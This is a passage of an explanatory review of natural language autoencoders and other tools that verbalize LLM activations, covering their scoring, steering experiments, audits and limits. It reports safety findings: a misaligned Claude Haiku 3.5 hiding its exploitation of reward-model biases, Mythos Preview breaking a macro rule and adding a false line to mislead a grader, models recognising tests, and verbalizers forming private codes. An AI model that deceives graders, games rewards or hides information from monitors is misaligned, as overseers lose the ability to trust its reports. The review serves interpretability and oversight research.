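| SelfIE, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.136 |
| Patchscopes, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.147 |

With an adapter, a Qwen model half Llama's size described Llama's activations nearly as well as Llama did, and a larger Qwen model did slightly better. Millicent Li and colleagues had earlier trained Ministral on Llama's activations without a separate alignment stage, but its accuracy was only 0% to 20%, compared with 41% to 84% for Llama. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also used a single linear layer, trained on ordinary text, to let a large Gemma model describe features from smaller ones.

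These results support the architectural explanation, at least for information about the input. The questions in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* concern the topic, facts and gist of a text, so a model given the text could answer them. Removing the activations while keeping the trained decoder had little effect on classification questions but greatly reduced performance on facts and gists, so the activations did supply details of the text. The paper describes the answers as a readout of what an activation contains, not a causal explanation.

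None of these comparisons uses knowledge that only the task model has, such as the shuffled biographies, so they don't show whether an outside model could retrieve such knowledge equally well. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations help observers predict its behaviour better than a stronger model's explanations do. The comparisons don't fully account for this finding, because those explanations involved no transfer of activations. A model may have an advantage there because it can repeat much the same computation when it explains a case. Singh and colleagues accept that this self-simulation gives a model privileged access, but they don't count it as monitoring its own states.

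## Natural language autoencoders: explanations checked by rebuilding the activation, 2026

Researchers can train a verbalizer on questions only if they already know the answers, such as which instruction a model received. They seldom know what else an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published in May 2026 by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, presents a method that needs no known answers. The method trains one language model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from that description. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the activation's information.

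An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a restricted code and then reproduces the input from the code. In a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, the code is a few short passages of English.

### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues choose one layer of the task model, about two-thirds of the way through in most of their work, and scale its activations to length 1. An activation from a single token then goes through four steps:

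1. The verbalizer, a copy of the task model, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. A program puts the activation, multiplied by a constant, in place of one token's vector.
2. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages, less than 500 tokens in all.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the task model that ends at the chosen layer, receives this text inside another fixed prompt. It receives neither the activation nor the original input.
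4. A learned matrix and a learned constant vector convert the reconstructor's activation at its last token into the rebuilt activation.

A plain copy of the task model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in this way, so the researchers begin with a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. One text about Korean history breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude's summary includes the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the task model's last activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

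The summaries are one model's guess at what another might represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, and the style of the summaries persists through the rest of training.

The main training uses no summaries. For an activation $h$, a description $z$ sampled from the verbalizer $V$, and the reconstructor $R$, the loss is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector:

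$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\left[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Each update changes its parameters to move its output closer to $h$. The verbalizer uses reinforcement learning, with $-\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$ as its reward, because sampled text has no usable gradient. Hendricks and colleagues faced the same problem with bird descriptions in 2016.

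For open models, the researchers use a method called GRPO, which samples several descriptions of the same activation and compares their rewards. If four descriptions had errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the average would be 0.25, so the update would make the first two more probable and the last two less probable. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) follows the same procedure on the open model Qwen3-8B, with groups of eight descriptions and 500 rounds of updates.

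The loss does not require readable English. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. Training therefore also penalises the verbalizer for moving too far from the wording it learned in the warm start.

### Fraction of variance explained

The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares its error with that of a system that always outputs the average activation $\bar h$:

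$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than using the average activation every time. Here is an invented example with two activations of two numbers each.

| | Original | Rebuilt after the warm start | Rebuilt after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First activation | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.3) |
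| Second activation | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.9) |
| Average squared error | | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| FVE | | 0.36 | 0.70 |

The average activation is (0.5, 0.5), and each original activation has a squared distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from it. After full training the errors are 0.13 and 0.17, which average 0.15, so the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.70.

The real NLAs improved by about as much. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so the gains slow down as training continues.

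*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that researchers validate released NLAs with the same score that training optimises. The score also weights all variance equally. If the direction that decides an answer accounts for 1% of the variance, a description that omits it lowers the score by only 0.01.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran five other tests, in which they knew something the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores on all five rose during training, though some only slightly. On a set of classification questions, the score of the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers add that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five, so these tests can compare one NLA with another but can't show that an NLA reveals anything beyond the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language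 Autoencoders* proposes harder questions, about things a model could use to predict text but would not state when asked, such as the native language of a person who wrote an essay in English.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

An NLA can also turn an edited description back into a vector, which lets researchers test whether the described content affects the task model's output. In the best-known example, Opus 4.6 is given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and normally completes the couplet with a line that ends in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

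The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description. They ran the reconstructor on both versions and added the difference $\Delta$ to the task model's activation at the line break:

$$\Delta=R(z_{\text{mouse}})-R(z_{\text{rabbit}}),\qquad h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or higher, the model no longer rhymed with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat".

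This is good evidence that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme, but weaker evidence that the activation contains a plan. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise, a vector built from text full of the word "mouse" might simply make "mouse" more likely. Their second experiment avoids this problem. A line of code in Opus 4.6's system prompt states that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asks for a random odd number. The model usually answers with an even one and never mentions the reward. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalised instead, the resulting vector made odd answers much more common than a random vector did. The edit contained no odd numbers, so it can't have worked by promoting particular words. However, small changes to the prompt alter the model's behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's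 public interface.

### A Russian answer to an English question

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In this conversation and four others, which switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

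This suggested that the model had learned to detect signs of a user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The finding does not depend on trusting the NLA, because the researchers used it only to decide where to look. A question-answering verbalizer would have been less help, because nobody would have thought to ask whether the user was Russian.

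In another case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then used its own result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported this account. Deception also came up in the descriptions, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

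### Signs that a model recognises a test

Before releasing a model, companies test how it behaves in invented situations. The results are less informative if the model changes its behaviour because it recognises the test. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to shut it down and that Kyle is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and in one transcript its written reasoning never mentioned that this might be a test. But the NLA described one of the model's activations as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

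Researchers cannot directly verify whether the model recognised the test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the NLA's measure rose and fell when it should. For each transcript, they used the NLA to describe the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses. A grading model flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The grader's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

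- On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model's own words never mentioned a test.
- Among 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work inside Anthropic, it flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- The researchers steered the model with a vector made from prompts that said it was being tested. Adding the vector raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
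- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The low rate for ordinary work is reassuring because the rule is easy to trigger. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the rule would flag about 39% of harmless transcripts. The measure can also miss cases, and in the blackmail scenario it flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written remarks did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long.

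The measure therefore tracks some difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this difference may not be a belief about being tested. An activation that represented artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes in the same way. The measure is still useful for comparing one evaluation with another, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend.

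### Finding a hidden objective

In another test, an AI agent had to discover what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Other researchers had trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases shared by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model contained knowledge of the biases as a documented phenomenon.

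Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data. A typical agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the response and found descriptions that mentioned known reward model biases. Agents with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation into a few features from a large learned list, found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of reward model biases. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, which included the invented study, search alone worked well and the NLA brought no benefit. Agents with access to all the training data mostly searched data from the later stages of training instead, and the NLA raised their success rate.

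The verbalizer had an advantage in this test because it began as a copy of the misaligned model, and its own parameters held what that model had learned about the study. Millicent Li and colleagues had already shown that a verbalizer can answer from its own training when the activation does not contain the fact. However, an NLA for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. If the general idea of reward models had come only from the verbalizer's parameters, the choice of layer should have mattered less. The source of the idea matters little to an auditor who only wants a lead.

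### Details that are not in the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions often make false claims about the input. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description cited a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the FVE rose.

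On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim on a related subject harmed it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. The results were too noisy to check a single claim this way. Repetition was a better guide, as claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method. All these checks concern claims about the input, so they don't cover a claim such as "the model is planning to deceive", which can't be compared with any text.

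Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined why the reconstruction score doesn't remove false details. The study used a released NLA for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B and changed one claim at a time, as one might change "March" to "May" in a description of an awards ceremony. A claim counts as grounded if the change lowers the reconstruction score by more than a cutoff:

$$\tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z_{\neg c})>\tau$$

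Here $z_{\neg c}$ is the description with claim $c$ altered. The score $\tilde r$ measures how closely the rebuilt activation's direction matches the original's, with 0 being the match with unrelated activations and 1 a perfect match. Whole descriptions scored 0.84 on average. Of 1,517 specific claims, only 4.2% were grounded at a cutoff of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10.

These figures are lower bounds. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, a related method detected it only 28% of the time. If the main test missed as much, the middle figure would rise to about 7.5%, which is still low. The score stayed about the same when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions but fell sharply when the main content words were masked, so it depends on the subject of the text and hardly at all on the details.

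Many of the specific details may never have been in the activation. Linear classifiers called probes recovered the gist of the text from a single activation 18% of the time and specific facts 6% of the time, after correction for guessing. If an activation doesn't record the month of a ceremony, "March" and "May" lead to equally good reconstructions, so training doesn't reward the correct month. This would explain why the false claims about the input did not decline.

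### False words that help the reconstruction

A verbalizer and a reconstructor train together, so they could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by rewriting the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their passages and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarising them in two or three sentences lowered it much more, but a summary also removes real information. The tests are good evidence that these NLAs don't encode hidden information in word order or unusual phrasing.

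A code could also consist of false statements, and translation would leave it intact. For example, the verbalizer might write "the buyer wants a lamp" whenever the seller is angry, and the reconstructor might learn to rebuild the activation for an angry seller from the word "lamp". If the explanation were translated into French, "lampe" would work just as well.

Dingeto found codes of this kind in small artificial worlds, a story and a marketplace, where each text fills the slots of a template and the experimenter knows what every activation could contain. All five standard training runs produced false wording that the reconstruction depended on. The share of claims that were grounded exceeded the share that were true by 30 to 80 percentage points. One code used a slot whose value had not yet appeared in the text, so the activation could not have contained that value.

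To confirm that these were private conventions, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with that verbalizer. In the slots with codes, the grounded share fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop was not due to the new reconstructor being worse overall.

The two sets of results are compatible because the Claude NLAs passed tests for hidden phrasing, while Dingeto's toy systems failed a different test, for false content. The toy texts' tiny vocabulary and rigid format may make private codes easier to form. The audit of the released Qwen NLA found missing details rather than private codes. Replacing the reconstructor of a large NLA would directly test whether it uses such codes.

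### Training the task model to be readable

Dingeto first tried to repair the verbalizer by rewarding it for grounded claims. Its reward rose, but an independent check showed no increase in grounded claims. The verbalizer had only learned to present its sentences differently. Training the task model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions was worse, because it erased content that probes could previously decode.

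The method that worked, RECAP, leaves the verbalizer's training alone and adds small linear classifiers to the task model's. Each one must predict a chosen fact, such as whether a certain word has recently occurred, from the activation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next token, the second is the loss of the added classifiers, and $w$ sets the weight of the second term. This training pushes the task model to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear classifier can read. In the artificial worlds, new verbalizers then stated these facts correctly almost every time, without private codes, and the task model's loss on text rose by only 0.001.

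The results were more mixed for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. The last two rows of the table give the probability that a newly trained probe scores a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Stated words that were really in the text | 6% | 44% |
| Words in the text that the description stated | 7% | 29% |
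| Probe separates true from false claims | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| The same, after edits designed to fool the score | 0.51 | 0.95 |

For the last row, a program replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones, choosing the changes that worsened the reconstruction score least. This selection removed about 87% of the penalty for a false word, so anyone relying on the score would have missed most of these false words. The RECAP probe detected them because it reads the activation, which the edits can't change.

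Even with RECAP, more than half of the stated words were wrong, so the probe is a better source than the sentence. But the probe covers only facts that someone chose in advance, so it lacks the main attraction of an NLA, whose explanations can include things nobody thought to ask about. The readable form also fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stay in place. Replacing the activation hardly changed the model's behaviour, which shows that a fact can be readable without being used. Dingeto therefore describes RECAP as showing what an activation stores, not what the model does with it.

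### Identifying an activation or explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction would be the wrong test of an explanation even if every claim about the input were true. A description has to identify the activation for the reconstructor, but it doesn't have to explain what the activation does. They imagine a description with two parts. The first says that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, the second could be false or missing without changing the score.

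They contrast this with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". The researchers replaced this feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, the replacement would have changed nothing. The reconstruction test involves no prediction about how replacing a feature would change the model's answer.

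Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that their loss does not require faithful descriptions, and they support each of their case studies with other evidence. Šekrst and Geld reply that the advice to confirm a description by other means may be impossible to follow in the cases that matter most for safety, such as hidden objectives or deception in a released model, because there is no record to check the description against. This is slightly overstated, since researchers can edit a description and steer with the result in any model, whether or not they know its objectives, as they did with the rewarded numbers. But such an experiment shows only that the activation affects the choice. As Šekrst and Geld say of that case, the steering would look the same whether the activation held a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs.

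They also worry that people outside the field will misunderstand these descriptions. Anthropic announced the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". The technical paper avoids that wording, but news reports repeated it. A regulator who took it literally might treat a description as the model's testimony, or treat the absence of a worrying description as proof that the model had done nothing wrong.

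### Rebuilding the text instead

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to reduce invented details by changing what the system has to rebuild. Their method, AVPO, reconstructs the source text from the activation of its last token. A separate language model then answers questions from the reconstructed text alone. When an answer is wrong, a reader can check whether the detail was already missing from the reconstructed text.

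The first stage learns from source texts of up to 64 tokens. The researchers then sample eight reconstructions of each text, score them and train the system to prefer the better ones. The score combines three parts:

$$\text{score}=\lambda_g G+\lambda_d D+\lambda_a A$$

$G$ measures how well the reconstruction supports answers about the gist, $D$ measures the same for details, and $A$ measures how many names and numbers the reconstruction shares with the source. The weights $\lambda$ add up to 1. If the source sentence is about an awards ceremony hosted by Carl Reiner, a reconstruction with the wrong host would score lower on $D$ and $A$, but the same error might not lower an NLA's score.

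The table gives the scores, out of 100, for activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences are repeats.

| Method | Gist | Details | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 42.2 | 52.7 | – |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 45.4 | 53.1 | – |
| AVPO before preference training | 41.5 | 50.0 | 0.6% |
| AVPO after four rounds, with Llama | 59.3 | 62.4 | 28.4% |
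| AVPO after four rounds, with Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 62.3 | 36.6% |

Preference training scored up to 17.1 points higher on gist and up to 9.3 higher on details than the best earlier method, but it also made more than a quarter of the outputs highly repetitive. Qwen3-32B both supplied the training rewards and judged the final answers, so part of the gain may come from learning what that model scores highly. A different judge scored the tests on harmful requests and clinical summaries. In the summaries, AVPO invented patients' names far less often than verbalizers trained on questions.

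The main comparison does not include NLAs, and AVPO and NLAs have different goals. AVPO is trained to reproduce the actual input text, which rewards accurate details. But a perfect reconstruction would add nothing for anyone who already has the input. The input did not contain the rhyme that Opus 4.6 had not yet written or the faulty assumption about a user's native language, so training a system to reproduce the input does not reward it for reporting them.

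### Use at Anthropic

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one training transcript, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a piece of code, but it used one and added a line stating that it had not. Its written output gave no reason, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and described the added line as a way to mislead the grader.

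The amount of computation required limits how widely the method can be used. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the main training took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The NLA then writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. An NLA doesn't need retraining for every new version of a model, though. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs lose little of their FVE when applied to lightly fine-tuned versions of the original model.

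Demand for such tools is growing as written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey adds that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.
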